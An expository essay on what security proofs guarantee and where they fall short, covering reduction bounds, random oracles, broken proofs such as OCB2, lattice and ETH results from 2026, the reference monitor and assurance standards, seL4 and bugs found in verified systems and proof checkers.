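If Eve asks for q signatures, Bob's plan works with probability (1 − f)^q × f. The best choice of f is 1/(q + 1), which gives a probability of about 1/(eq), where e is about 2.718. Bob's chance of inverting RSA is therefore Eve's chance of forging divided by about eq. Bob's chance can't exceed the best possible chance of inverting RSA, so Eve's chance is at most about eq times that best chance.

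If a signer issues 2^30 signatures, about a billion, and nobody with Eve's resources can invert RSA with probability above 2^−80, then the bound on forgery is e × 2^30 × 2^−80, or about 2^−49. That is one chance in roughly 400 trillion, which is still reassuring but is about three billion times the bound on inverting RSA. An earlier proof by Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway multiplied the RSA probability by the number of messages that Eve hashes. She can hash messages on her own computer, perhaps 2^60 times, which would weaken the bound to 2^−20, or one in a million.

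A loose bound does not mean that an attack exists. Nobody knows an easier way to forge these signatures than inverting RSA, and in 2012 Saqib Kakvi and Eike Kiltz found a tight proof from a stronger assumption. But sometimes an attack does exploit the lost factor. Suppose a bank gives each of 2^20 customers an 80-bit key for stamping messages, and a thief needs only one of the keys. The thief collects every customer's stamp on the same message, then guesses keys. Each guess could match any of about a million stamps, so the thief can expect to find a key after about 2^60 guesses instead of 2^80. This speedup equals the factor that the usual proof for many customers loses, which is the number of customers.

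A designer can make up for the loss by using a longer key, although this slows the system down. If the designer relies on the existence of a proof and ignores its bound, the chosen key may be too short for the proof to guarantee anything.

### The assumption underneath

Nobody has proved that inverting RSA, or any other problem behind public-key cryptography, is hard. The evidence that these problems are hard is that people have publicly tried to solve them and failed. SIKE also had a security proof. Castryck and Decru broke SIKE by solving the problem that the proof assumed to be hard, without finding a mistake in the proof itself.

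A proof that P ≠ NP would not fill this gap. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check efficiently. If the two were equal, public-key cryptography would fail, because an attacker can efficiently check a guess at a secret key. But P ≠ NP would guarantee only that some problems in NP have no efficient method that works in every case. A cipher needs problems that are hard in nearly every case, since users pick their keys at random. Factoring might be easy even if P ≠ NP, because nobody has shown that it is among the hardest problems in NP. P ≠ NP also concerns only how difficulty grows as inputs get longer, so proving it would not settle whether a 2,048-bit key is long enough.

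The one-time pad needs no such assumption. The sender writes the message as a string of bits, takes a random key of the same length, and flips each message bit where the key has a 1. For any given ciphertext, each possible message of that length corresponds to exactly one key, and all keys are equally likely. One key decrypts the ciphertext to "attack north" and another to "attack south", and the ciphertext gives Eve no evidence about which was sent. Her advantage is exactly zero even if she has unlimited computing power.

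In the 1940s Claude Shannon proved that the one-time pad has perfect secrecy. He also proved that any cipher with perfect secrecy needs at least as many possible keys as messages, so no design can avoid the long key. The proof for the one-time pad holds only if the key is random, secret and used only once. In the early 1940s Soviet clerks printed duplicate pages of key, and American codebreakers used the duplicates to read all or part of about 3,000 messages. The proof also covers secrecy but not tampering. Flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the message, so an attacker who knows the layout of a payment order can change the amount without being able to read it.

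### Models that leave something out

Coron's proof has another gap. Bob chose the hash values, but in real life Eve runs a published hash function on her own computer and would notice if he made up the answers. The proof replaces the hash function with an imaginary one, a *random oracle*, which everyone has to consult and which answers each new question at random. Designers then use an ordinary hash function in its place and hope the scheme stays secure.

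Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi (1998), in *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, proved that a scheme can be secure with a random oracle but insecure when a real hash function replaces it. In a simple version of their idea, a program is designed around a particular hash function. It behaves normally, except that it reveals its secret key if the oracle's answer to a message equals that function's answer. With a true random oracle, the two answers will practically never match, so the program is secure. If a designer uses that hash function as the oracle, they always match, and the program reveals its key to anyone who sends it a message.

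A designer could avoid this problem by choosing a different hash function, but Canetti and colleagues constructed schemes that are provably secure with a random oracle and insecure with every real hash function. Roughly, the attacker submits a description of the hash function in use, and the scheme checks the description against the oracle. Canetti and colleagues called these schemes "unnatural" and did not suggest that any published scheme had the same defect. But their result refutes the common belief that a random-oracle proof rules out structural flaws in a design.

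Even without random oracles, a model can make a design look more secure than it is. The model behind DFC's proof left out some attacks, and a model can also leave out timing attacks like Bernstein's and other faults in software and hardware. Toorani (2016), in *Security Protocols in a Nutshell*, considers a proof useless if its model omits attacks that happen in practice.

### Proofs that are wrong

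OCB2 encrypts messages with a block cipher such as AES and lets the recipient detect tampering. Rogaway published it in 2004 with a security proof, and it became part of an international standard in 2009. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu showed that an attacker who sees the encryption of one well-chosen message can forge another that the recipient will accept. Other researchers soon extended the attack to read encrypted messages, and the standards body withdrew OCB2.

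The flaw was in how OCB2 used AES, not in AES itself. OCB2 applies a changing mask to the cipher's input, and for some blocks it masks the output as well. The proof relied on a rule that no mask may be used both on an input alone and on an input and output together, but OCB2's decryption procedure could break that rule. The theorem about the masked cipher was correct, but OCB2 did not meet its conditions, and nobody pointed this out for 14 years.

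Mistakes of this sort are common enough for software to find in bulk. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Olejnik and Naskrecki, 2026) describes using AI agents to attack published cryptographic constructions, and reports eight that fail at the parameters their designers stated or don't meet their designers' claims. One was a commitment scheme, which is meant to work like a sealed envelope, but the sender could open it to show any message. Another was a voting protocol that failed to let coerced voters conceal how they had voted. Every failure was "one level above the assumption", so checking only that the underlying problem was hard would have missed it.

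Proof-checking software can catch errors in the reasoning. Barthe describes tools such as CertiCrypt and EasyCrypt. A cryptographer writes the games as small programs, and the computer checks each step from one game to the next. Researchers have used EasyCrypt to verify a central protocol in Amazon's key management service, and another team extended a proof for an RSA encryption scheme down to the machine instructions. A checker would probably have stopped the OCB2 proof at the step that needed the rule about masks, because it lets a user apply a theorem only after showing that its conditions hold.

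Proof-checking tools lag well behind the literature, though. In 2026 Dziembowski and colleagues produced what they believe is the first full machine-checked proof of a textbook construction from the 1980s. Their tool, like most others, does not check that Bob's procedure runs in a reasonable time, so a person still has to. Without that check the theorem could be worthless, because a Bob who takes 2^200 steps could break most schemes without Eve's help. A checker also cannot provide evidence that RSA is hard to invert, or reveal that real attackers can measure how long a computation takes.

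### The dispute over "provable security"

Neal Koblitz, one of the inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes brought these complaints together in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, a paper they first circulated in 2004. They objected to the term "provable security" because it suggests certainty, and preferred "reductionist" arguments. They showed that designers often quoted a theorem and then chose key lengths as if the reduction were tight. They also described the history of OAEP, a way of preparing messages for RSA encryption. From 1994, cryptographers believed OAEP had been proved secure against a strong kind of attack, but in 2001 Victor Shoup found a gap in the proof. Others then repaired the proof for RSA.

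Oded Goldreich replied in the 2006 essay *On Post-Modern Cryptography*. He thought that Koblitz and Menezes were blaming rigorous analysis for the mistakes of people who misread its results. They also disagreed about what the random-oracle theorem, which Goldreich co-authored, showed. Koblitz and Menezes were reassured that experts had to build something so contrived to make a random-oracle proof fail. Goldreich did not accept that a feeling for which schemes are natural could replace a proof. When Koblitz took the argument to a general mathematical audience in 2007, Boaz Barak and Jonathan Katz were among those who wrote in to defend the field.

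Koblitz and Menezes were right about how people should read proofs. The factor of 2^30 in Coron's bound still applies when it is inconvenient for a designer, and OCB2 later gave them a better example than OAEP. Their argument is weaker as a reason to do without proofs. Definitions are valuable even when a proof is wrong, because they let attackers and designers agree on what would count as a break. A proof also gives reviewers something specific to check. Inoue and Minematsu traced the break of OCB2 to a mismatch between the scheme and its proof, and the same analysis showed that the closely related schemes OCB1 and OCB3 were not affected.

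### The lattice results of November 2026

Anthropic's four papers on lattice cryptography tested how much assurance a proof gives when its assumption weakens. The NIST standards ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures, both rest on a problem called learning with errors (LWE). The task is to find several hundred unknown whole numbers from a long list of equations, each slightly off. If the equations were exact, they could be solved with school algebra, by adding and subtracting them, but in LWE this makes the small errors accumulate until they swamp the answer.

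A list of unrelated equations takes up a lot of space, since 512 unknowns would need 512 × 512, or 262,144, coefficients. The smallest version of ML-KEM uses equations with a repeating pattern, so 1,024 numbers determine all the coefficients. Its public key is 800 bytes long, compared with 9,616 bytes for the smallest version of FrodoKEM, a similar system without the pattern. Cryptographers call equations with the pattern "structured" and those without it "unstructured". The best practical attacks made no real use of the pattern (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*), so designers assumed that both kinds were about equally hard to break.

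Anthropic's main paper describes a quantum algorithm that does use the pattern. Its running time depends on the degree n, which is the length of each repeating block, and the rank k, which measures the number of blocks. CIRG, the review panel, gives the time as roughly n^(poly(k) log n), where poly(k) is some polynomial in the rank. For a fixed rank, this grows far more slowly than an exponential. Leaving out constants, doubling n from 256 to 512 would increase an exponential running time from 2^256 to 2^512, but a running time of n^(log n) only from 2^64 to 2^81.

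Those figures show only how the attack's cost grows, and they leave out constant factors that are enormous. The panel used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate its cost, and concluded that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Otto (2026) points out in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that 2^1000 has 302 digits. Guessing the 256-bit random seed from which ML-KEM generates a key would take far fewer operations. The standards also keep n fixed at 256 and gain strength by raising the rank, which suits the attack least because its cost rises exponentially with a polynomial in the rank.

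The security proofs for ML-KEM are as valid as before, but people disagree about what remains of the assumption behind them. Shortly before the paper came out, the quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that structured LWE could "no longer be considered quantumly hard". When NIST chose these systems, he had asked why it did not accept larger keys in return for a less structured problem, and he never got an answer that fully made sense to him. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes an update Aaronson added after the paper appeared, which says that the paper's practical effect might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the resources needed for higher ranks.

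NIST (2026) announced on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. It also told organisations to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. This is compatible with Aaronson's view because two separate assumptions are involved. The first is that the computation needed to solve structured LWE on a quantum computer grows exponentially with block length. Anthropic's algorithm refutes this for small ranks. The second, which users rely on, is that solving the problem at the sizes in the standards is infeasible. The main evidence for the second assumption is still that the best known attacks are far too slow.

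The growth assumption matters to users indirectly, because designers usually respond to better attacks with a larger version of the same system. CIRG notes that lengthening the blocks would now add much less quantum security than people had believed. The panel also thinks it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack soon, but it regards their effect on the resources needed at real key sizes as the key open question. Anthropic said the result had lowered its "long-term confidence" in the two standards, though it still counts them among the strongest public-key systems available.

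The other three papers strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices, but they do not settle whether those lattices are secure. In September, *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) had described a method that takes less than exponential time to solve some kinds of unstructured LWE, those with unusually small errors or an unusually large range of values. The gain is slight. Apart from a constant, the method divides the exponent by the logarithm of the logarithm of n, the number of unknowns, which is about 1.9 for 640 unknowns and 2.6 for a million. Hu notes that the analysis does not directly apply to ML-KEM.

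### A fallen hypothesis

In a footnote, CIRG distinguishes Anthropic's algorithm from another recent line of attack on structured lattices. That line of attack needs no quantum computer and uses OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH concerns a puzzle with n switches and a list of rules. Each rule gives a position for three of the switches, and is satisfied if at least one of them is in its given position. The task is to find a setting of the switches that satisfies every rule. Trying every setting takes 2^n steps. Researchers had found faster methods, but Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that the time would always grow exponentially, like 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero.

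OpenAI's model refuted this in October 2026 with a method whose running time grows more slowly than any such exponential, and the company checked the result in the proof checker Lean. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that Impagliazzo and Paturi joined the outside team that reviewed the work. Impagliazzo called the first version "completely unreadable", and the team produced a clearer one before publication.

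Many problems can be rewritten as switch puzzles, so a faster method for solving the puzzle can give a faster attack on a cipher. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) derives such an attack. ChatGPT wrote the derivation, prompted by the cryptographer Nigel Smart. It turns structured LWE into a network of yes-or-no constraints and applies OpenAI's theorem to it. The attack is slightly faster than exponential, but only at sizes so large that it never overtakes existing attacks in practice.

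In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated how large those sizes are for the original puzzle. On any input with fewer than 2^131071 switches and rules, OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting. That threshold has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store a puzzle large enough for the algorithm to save any time. The hypothesis that theorists had relied on for 27 years was false, but refuting it has not helped anyone solve real puzzles faster.

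CIRG recommends using the highest security level that each application can support, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and building systems so that operators can replace a scheme quickly. NIST has already chosen HQC, which does not use lattices, as a backup for ML-KEM. Combining two schemes adds less protection if the assumptions behind them are likely to fail together. A general advance like OpenAI's could weaken several schemes at once if someone made it practical.

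## How are computer systems built and checked to withstand attackers?

A sound cipher doesn't protect secrets if an intruder can take over the computer that runs it. Security engineers have faced this problem since the 1960s, when universities and government departments began letting many people share one machine. At first they hired experts to break in, then fixed the flaws the experts found. In 1972 a panel advising the US Air Force concluded that this method would never produce a computer that anyone could trust with secrets. The panel proposed building systems around a part small enough for people to check completely.

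### Break in, repair, repeat

The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to work on the same computer. Otherwise it had to buy separate machines or clear every user to the highest level, at an extra cost of perhaps $100 million a year. But a shared machine would have to withstand a malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to seize control of it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported that no commercial system could do this. The designers of commercial systems had expected accidents and had dismissed deliberate attack as unrealistic.

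The panel knew of several "tiger teams", groups of experts who test a system by trying to break into it, and all of them had succeeded. In one case, the Defense Intelligence Agency extensively tested a system called DIAOLS, then let teams from across the intelligence community attack it between July 1971 and August 1972. According to the history site Multicians, the attackers gained control of the machine from a remote terminal.

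The panel's main objection was that a tiger team's failure would not prove a system secure, since the result would depend on the team's skill. Fixing the flaws a team found would give no assurance that it had found them all, and if it found none, Anderson wrote, "the security state of the system is unknown". Dijkstra made the same point about ordinary bugs in a lecture that year.

For the systems of that period, a failed attack is only slightly better evidence of security than "unknown" suggests. Suppose a system has a 99% chance of containing a serious flaw, which is consistent with a record in which every attack succeeds, and the team would find such a flaw 90% of the time. Under the formula for ciphers that survive public attack, a system that survives the team's attack still has a 91% chance of being flawed.

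Two Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, then attacked Multics, an operating system that designers at MIT and elsewhere had planned with security in mind from the start. In *Multics Security Evaluation*, Karger and Schell (1974) judged its design significantly better than those of its contemporaries, but they found ways in through the hardware, the software and the operating procedures. They bypassed a hardware check on memory access, forged a user identity that was supposed to be unforgeable, reached the password file and altered the records that would have exposed them. Saltzer (1974) circulated *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes*, MIT's latest list of known but unrepaired holes, in February of that year.

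The officers also planted a hole of their own, known as a trap door, in Multics on the MIT machine that developers used. Honeywell, which sold Multics, unknowingly shipped it to the Pentagon. The trap door was harmless, but changing a single instruction would have made it dangerous. The officers' report hinted at it, but nobody found it until about a year after publication, when an audit at General Motors turned up an odd error.

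An attacker can also make a trap door respond only to a secret key, like the master password in the earlier example of a program that accepts any 64-bit number. Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, call quality testing and hired hackers "utterly useless" for finding such trap doors. In their original report, they described one that is even harder to find, in which the attacker alters the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. The compiler then inserts the trap door into the operating system and into every new copy of itself, so people reading the source code of either see nothing wrong. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, later built such a compiler and described it in his Turing Award lecture.

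### The reference monitor

The panel proposed a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The list works like a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and entries such as "read" or "write". If a clerk's program tries to change a file that the clerk may only read, the monitor blocks the change.

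The monitor must meet three requirements. It must be tamper-proof, since an attacker who can change the monitor can change its answers. The computer must invoke it on every access, because attackers will use any route that avoids it. It must also be small enough to analyse and test completely, or nobody can know it works correctly in every case.

Anderson showed how Honeywell's GCOS III operating system failed on all three counts. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but it suspended this check whenever the operating system did something on the program's behalf, such as reading a disk. The whole operating system could not count as the monitor either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to check, and tiger teams had already broken into it several times.

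The panel still wanted testing, and it asked for a monitor small enough for "analysis and tests, the completeness of which can be assured". Two years later, Karger and Schell restated the requirement as small enough to be "proven correct". The panel's plan also called for someone to prove that a mathematical model of the monitor was secure, and for the builders then to demonstrate that the design and the code matched the model.

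A reference monitor solves only part of the problem. The panel left identity checks, physical security and the protection of communications to other measures, and it assumed that the hardware worked. The monitor also does not stop users from misusing access that the list allows.

### Standards that ask for proof and attack

In 1983 the US Defense Department turned these ideas into a standard, the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book after its cover. It graded systems from D, for minimal protection, up to A1. A system in class A1 needed no more security features than one in the class below, B3, but its developers had to give stronger evidence that the features worked. They had to write a mathematical model of the security policy and a formal specification of the top-level design, and show that the two agreed. An informal argument, rather than a proof, was enough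 to show that the code matched the specification.

Testers still had to attack Class A1 systems. They had to devise at least 25 of their own ways to try to get around the protections and spend at least three months testing. For the C classes, which required no formal model, the minimums were five attempts and one month. The standard therefore required more attack testing for classes with stronger evidence from design and proof.

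Multics reached class B2 in 1985, and very few systems ever reached A1. Digital Equipment Corporation designed an A1 system for its VAX computers but cancelled it in 1990 before selling it. Karger and Schell report that vendors blamed customers for refusing to pay for high assurance, while customers said no vendor had ever offered it in a mainstream product.

In the late 1990s an international standard, the Common Criteria, replaced the Orange Book and its European and Canadian counterparts. It has seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). At every level, independent evaluators try to break the product. The standard uses "attack potential" to grade the attacker that the product must withstand.

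| Level | Official description | Attack potential to withstand |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Basic |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | High |

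Evaluators calculate attack potential by adding up points for the time an attack takes, the expertise and equipment it needs, the attacker's knowledge of the design and the access required. In the general scoring table, an attack that takes one expert up to six months scores 17 for time and 6 for expertise. If the attack needs only public information and ordinary equipment, and access to the product is unrestricted, it scores no more points. The total of 23 counts as "high", so the product fails at EAL6 and EAL7. If the attack instead needs specialists in several fields, expertise scores 8 and the total of 25 is beyond "high", so the product can pass.

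A product can therefore hold the highest certificate even though its evaluators know how to break it, as long as the attack requires enough effort. The score also depends on how long the work takes at the time of the evaluation. If an AI system can do in a day what used to take six months, the points for time fall from 17 to 0, and a product that passed could fail a new evaluation even though its code hasn't changed.

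An assurance level also means little without the conditions attached to it. Microsoft's Windows 2000 earned EAL4 in 2002 against requirements that assumed well-managed, non-hostile users, which left out the malicious users the Air Force had worried about thirty years earlier.

Formal methods play a part at the highest assurance levels. Barthe describes an EAL7 certification supported by a machine-checked model of the JavaCard virtual machine, which runs programs on smart cards. But even EAL7 requires formal methods only for the design, so it doesn't require a formal proof that the code matches the design.

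### seL4, a kernel with a proof

A team in Sydney closed most of that gap for one small program. A kernel is the core of an operating system, and a fault in it can undermine everything that runs on it. seL4 is a microkernel, a very small kernel that shares out memory and processor time and controls which programs can reach which resources. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported in *seL4* the first machine-checked proof that the code of a complete, general-purpose kernel does exactly what its specification requires.

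The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The most abstract one might require the kernel to pick any program that is ready to run. A more detailed one gives the data structures and the method for choosing, and the third is the C code itself. The team proved that the detailed description allows everything the C code can do, and that the abstract description allows everything the detailed one allows. Anyone who wants to know whether the kernel could crash or loop forever can therefore study the abstract description, which is a third the size of the code.

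The theorem covers every sequence of requests a program can send to the kernel, including malicious ones. It therefore rules out whole families of attack, such as overflowing a buffer with an oversized input. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe later proofs that extended the result to the kernel's machine instructions and to its rules on access and the flow of information.

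The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly, which is written almost directly in machine instructions. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the first proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C and was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line of code. Klein and colleagues spent a little over two person-years designing and writing the kernel and about 20 on the proof, including nine on general tools. They expected the proof for a similar project to take only six person-years. The Linux kernel has more than 30 million lines, most of them to support particular devices. At the same ratio, its proof would be around 800 million lines long.

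Most of the work went into invariants, statements that must stay true whatever the kernel does. One of the simpler ones is that every backward link in a list points to the right item. The team had to show that no kernel operation breaks any of the more than 150 invariants, so a new feature could take a lot of work to verify. Adding interrupts and better memory management took several person-months to program and 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify.

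The proof found errors that had not surfaced when people used the kernel. Before verification of the C code began in earnest, student projects and work on a version for another processor had uncovered 16 defects. Verification then found 144 more. Many were typing mistakes or misreadings of the specification, but a good number could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. In one place, the code compared a hardware signal with the wrong value when checking whether an interrupt was waiting. Comparing the two counts is a little unfair to testing, because the students were using the kernel for other work and not looking for bugs.

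An EAL6 certificate for a program as large as seL4 would cost $87 million, by an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line of code. Klein and colleagues thought such a certificate would provide "far less assurance" than their proof. They expected a second verified kernel to take only about twice the effort of an ordinary one with no assurance.

### What the seL4 proof leaves out

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions that must hold for the theorems to apply to a real machine. The assembly code has to be correct, and so do about 1,200 lines of start-up code. The processor has to behave as the model predicts, with nobody having tampered with it. The kernel also has to manage the processor's caches properly, because the proof treats them as having no effect on its behaviour. In 2009 the compiler was on the list too, but for some processors an automatic tool now checks the compiler's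 output.

Many network cards and disks save time by writing to memory without going through the processor, so a faulty or malicious one could overwrite the kernel. The proof assumes either that a machine has no such devices or that they behave correctly. For the proof to apply, anyone who uses such a device has to verify the software that controls it.

Real hardware may be further from the model than this list suggests. In *seL4 as a CPU Driver*, Meier and Liu (2024) argue that seL4's hardware assumptions "don't match reality". They describe a modern chip as a network of components that run their own untrustworthy software, and propose deriving the assumptions from actual hardware.

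The kernel's record supports both the proof and the concerns about what the proof leaves out. The seL4 project says that nobody has found a functional error in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use since 2009. In that time, people have found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code, and in the proof's assumptions about hardware and compilers. The project still runs hundreds of tests for every change. Some test the unverified parts, while others check that the specification describes what the developers wanted, which no proof about the code can establish.

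### Attacking a helicopter from the inside

The US defence research agency DARPA tried this approach on vehicles in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which began in 2012. A red team easily found ways to take over an ordinary quadcopter. Engineers then rebuilt its software with seL4 and with programming languages that rule out common memory errors. The red team had six weeks with the source code but could not break in.

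Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot, was a harder test because it was a full-sized aircraft and its engineers could not rewrite all its software. They used seL4 to divide one of its computers into sealed compartments and left much of the older software running inside them. In 2015 the red team started with control of the compartment that held the camera software. The team could crash that software but could not reach the flight controls.

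These trials are more informative than an ordinary clean test result because the red team had already broken the unprotected system. That success gives a rough idea of the team's skill, whereas cryptographers usually lack such a measure of the attackers when a cipher survives their attacks. But a team that can find the obvious holes in a hobby drone may still miss subtle ones that might remain in a verified drone.

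The trials also show how a proof about one small part can protect a large system. The engineers needed confidence only that the kernel would contain the camera software, which nobody had proved correct. The 1972 panel had wanted a reference monitor to provide the same kind of containment.

### Code outside the proof

Other verified systems have had bugs outside their verified protocols. Distributed systems, in which several computers keep copies of the same data, are hard to get right because messages can arrive late, twice or never. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems with machine-checked proofs, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. It found 16 bugs: 11 in unverified code that connected the verified parts to the outside world, two in specifications and three in the verification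 tools. The researchers searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for errors in the verified protocols, but found none there.

The connecting code, which contained 11 of the bugs, was unverified. Verdi's servers handled each request as if it had arrived in one piece, and crashed when the network delivered only half of it. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but the code sent its messages by a method that can lose or duplicate packets. After a duplicate, a server could apply an old update again and overwrite newer data. The connecting code was only a few hundred lines long, so developers who know that the main program has a proof can focus their testing there. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests on that principle, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

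Tests of compilers gave a similar result on a larger scale. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote Csmith, a program that generates random but valid C programs. Regehr, a member of the team, explains that they compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested crashed on some programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

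The testers also ran Csmith on CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. Early versions had errors in the unverified front end, which reads the source code, but the optimising stages, which the proof covered, had none of the bugs that Csmith found in those stages of every other compiler tested. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, Csmith had found no case in which the latest development version produced wrong code. The testers were independent and used the same tool on all the compilers, so this is unusually good evidence that a proof removes errors from the code it covers.

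### When the specification is incomplete

A specification can omit something that users take for granted. IronFleet is supposed to carry out each request exactly once, even if the network delivers it twice. Its code did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the safeguard by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers said this was not a bug, because they had known about the omission and their definition of correctness did not include the property.

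A more consequential omission affected most of the world's Wi-Fi devices. When a phone joins a protected network, it and the router exchange four messages to agree on an encryption key. In 2005 researchers at Stanford proved that the exchange keeps the key secret and assures each side of the other's identity. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven published KRACK, an attack on this exchange.

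When the phone receives the third message, it installs the key, sends a reply, and starts numbering its packets from the beginning. If the reply gets lost, the router repeats the third message, and the phone installs the same key again and restarts the numbering. An attacker can force this by blocking the reply. The phone combines each packet with a stream of bits that depends only on the key and the packet's number, so it now uses the same stream for two different packets, the same mistake Soviet clerks made with their one-time pads. An attacker who can guess the contents of one packet can then work out the other with simple arithmetic.

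The Stanford theorem remains true, since the attacker never learns the key or impersonates either side. KRACK exposed a failure of specification, because the property the researchers had proved did not cover when, or how many times, a device should install the key. The flaw was easy to patch once somebody had noticed it, because a device only has to refuse to install a key it is already using.

A compiler can also be proved correct and still leave a program insecure because, as Barthe notes, the usual definition of compiler correctness does not require compilers to preserve security properties. Suppose a program overwrites a password in memory after using it. Because the program never reads that memory again, a compiler can delete the overwriting step to save time without changing the program's results. The password then stays in memory, where an intruder could find it.

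### When the hardware breaks an assumption

In January 2018 researchers revealed Spectre, a family of attacks on most modern processors. To save time, a processor predicts what a program will do next and starts doing it. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results. Programmers and verifiers had wrongly assumed that the discarded work left nothing behind for an attacker to see.

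Suppose a program checks that a number x is between 0 and 15 before it reads item x from a list of 16. An attacker supplies valid numbers until the processor predicts that the check will succeed, then supplies a very large one. Before the check finishes, the processor reads whatever lies at that distance from the list, perhaps one byte of a password. If the next instruction uses that byte to choose one of 256 other memory locations, the processor loads that location too. When the check fails, the processor discards the results, but the location stays in its cache of recently used data. The attacker then times a read from each of the 256 locations, and the fast one reveals the byte.

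Spectre works because of a faulty assumption about the processor. The program meets its specification, since it never returns an item from outside the list, and a proof of this is still valid. But the proof's model of the processor leaves out the cache and the clock. Bernstein relied on the same kind of omission when he recovered an AES key from a server's reply times.

seL4's developers had been open about this limit. Their proof that secrets do not leak between programs assumes that the model includes every channel through which information can flow, and seL4's own account says plainly that it does not. In practice the proof covers places where the kernel stores data but not differences in timing. Spectre therefore did not refute the theorem, but a user who had read it as "secrets cannot leak" would have been wrong.

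### When the checker is wrong

The remaining three bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in the tools used to verify IronFleet. Its developers had packaged a 64-bit proving program with 32-bit libraries, which made the program crash. A second tool read the verification output to see whether the proof had succeeded, but it stopped after the first message, which reported no errors, and missed the next one, which reported the crash. As a result, it would approve any program, including one that asserted something false.

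None of the three was in the core logic that decides whether a step in a proof is valid. seL4's developers reduce this risk by using a proof assistant called Isabelle. Its designers kept the code that users must trust as small as they could, and it can export a proof for a separate checker to examine. seL4's developers advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about its assumptions first. That was reasonable when people wrote the proofs, because a person was unlikely to prove something false by accidentally hitting a flaw in the checker.

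### Proofs and attacks by AI

AI systems have made it much easier to prove properties of software. In 2026, ten AI agents working without human help used the proof language Lean to build and verify lean-zip, which compresses files in the widely used zlib format. One of the main theorems they proved is that compressing up to a gigabyte of data and then decompressing it returns the original data.

That April a researcher had Anthropic's Claude attack lean-zip. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by kirancodes, describes how the researcher first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not learn that the code had a proof and give up. Claude ran 16 programs in parallel that fed lean-zip more than 105 million altered inputs over about 19 hours. Claude found no memory errors in the verified code, which it called "one of the most memory-safe codebases I've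 analyzed".

But Claude found two flaws outside it. The first was in the part of lean-zip that unpacks archives, about which the agents had proved nothing. An archive can include a figure for the size of the file inside it, and lean-zip used that figure without checking it. A 156-byte archive could therefore list a size of several exabytes, and the program would crash trying to reserve that much memory.

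The second was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. A computer that counts in 64 bits starts again from zero at 2^64, so if an attacker makes n equal to 2^64 − 1, the sum comes out as 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and tries to read far more data into them, overwriting the memory beyond them. The proofs had assumed that the runtime worked, and that assumption was wrong. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that date.

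The round-trip theorem is also weaker than it may sound. On its own, it would hold even if the compressor and decompressor left every file unchanged. It covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, whereas an attacker will send a file made another way. The agents proved other properties too, but someone still had to decide which ones were worth proving. AI can reduce the work needed for a proof like seL4's, which took 20 person-years, but a proof of the wrong property would still not have stopped KRACK.

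Making proofs easier to produce also makes the checker more important, because people cannot read them all. Anthropic has published a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that has 13 million lines, 65 times as many as the original seL4 proof. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed that a bug in Lean let a bogus proof of the same theorem, short enough to fit in a screenshot, appear as checked. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it.

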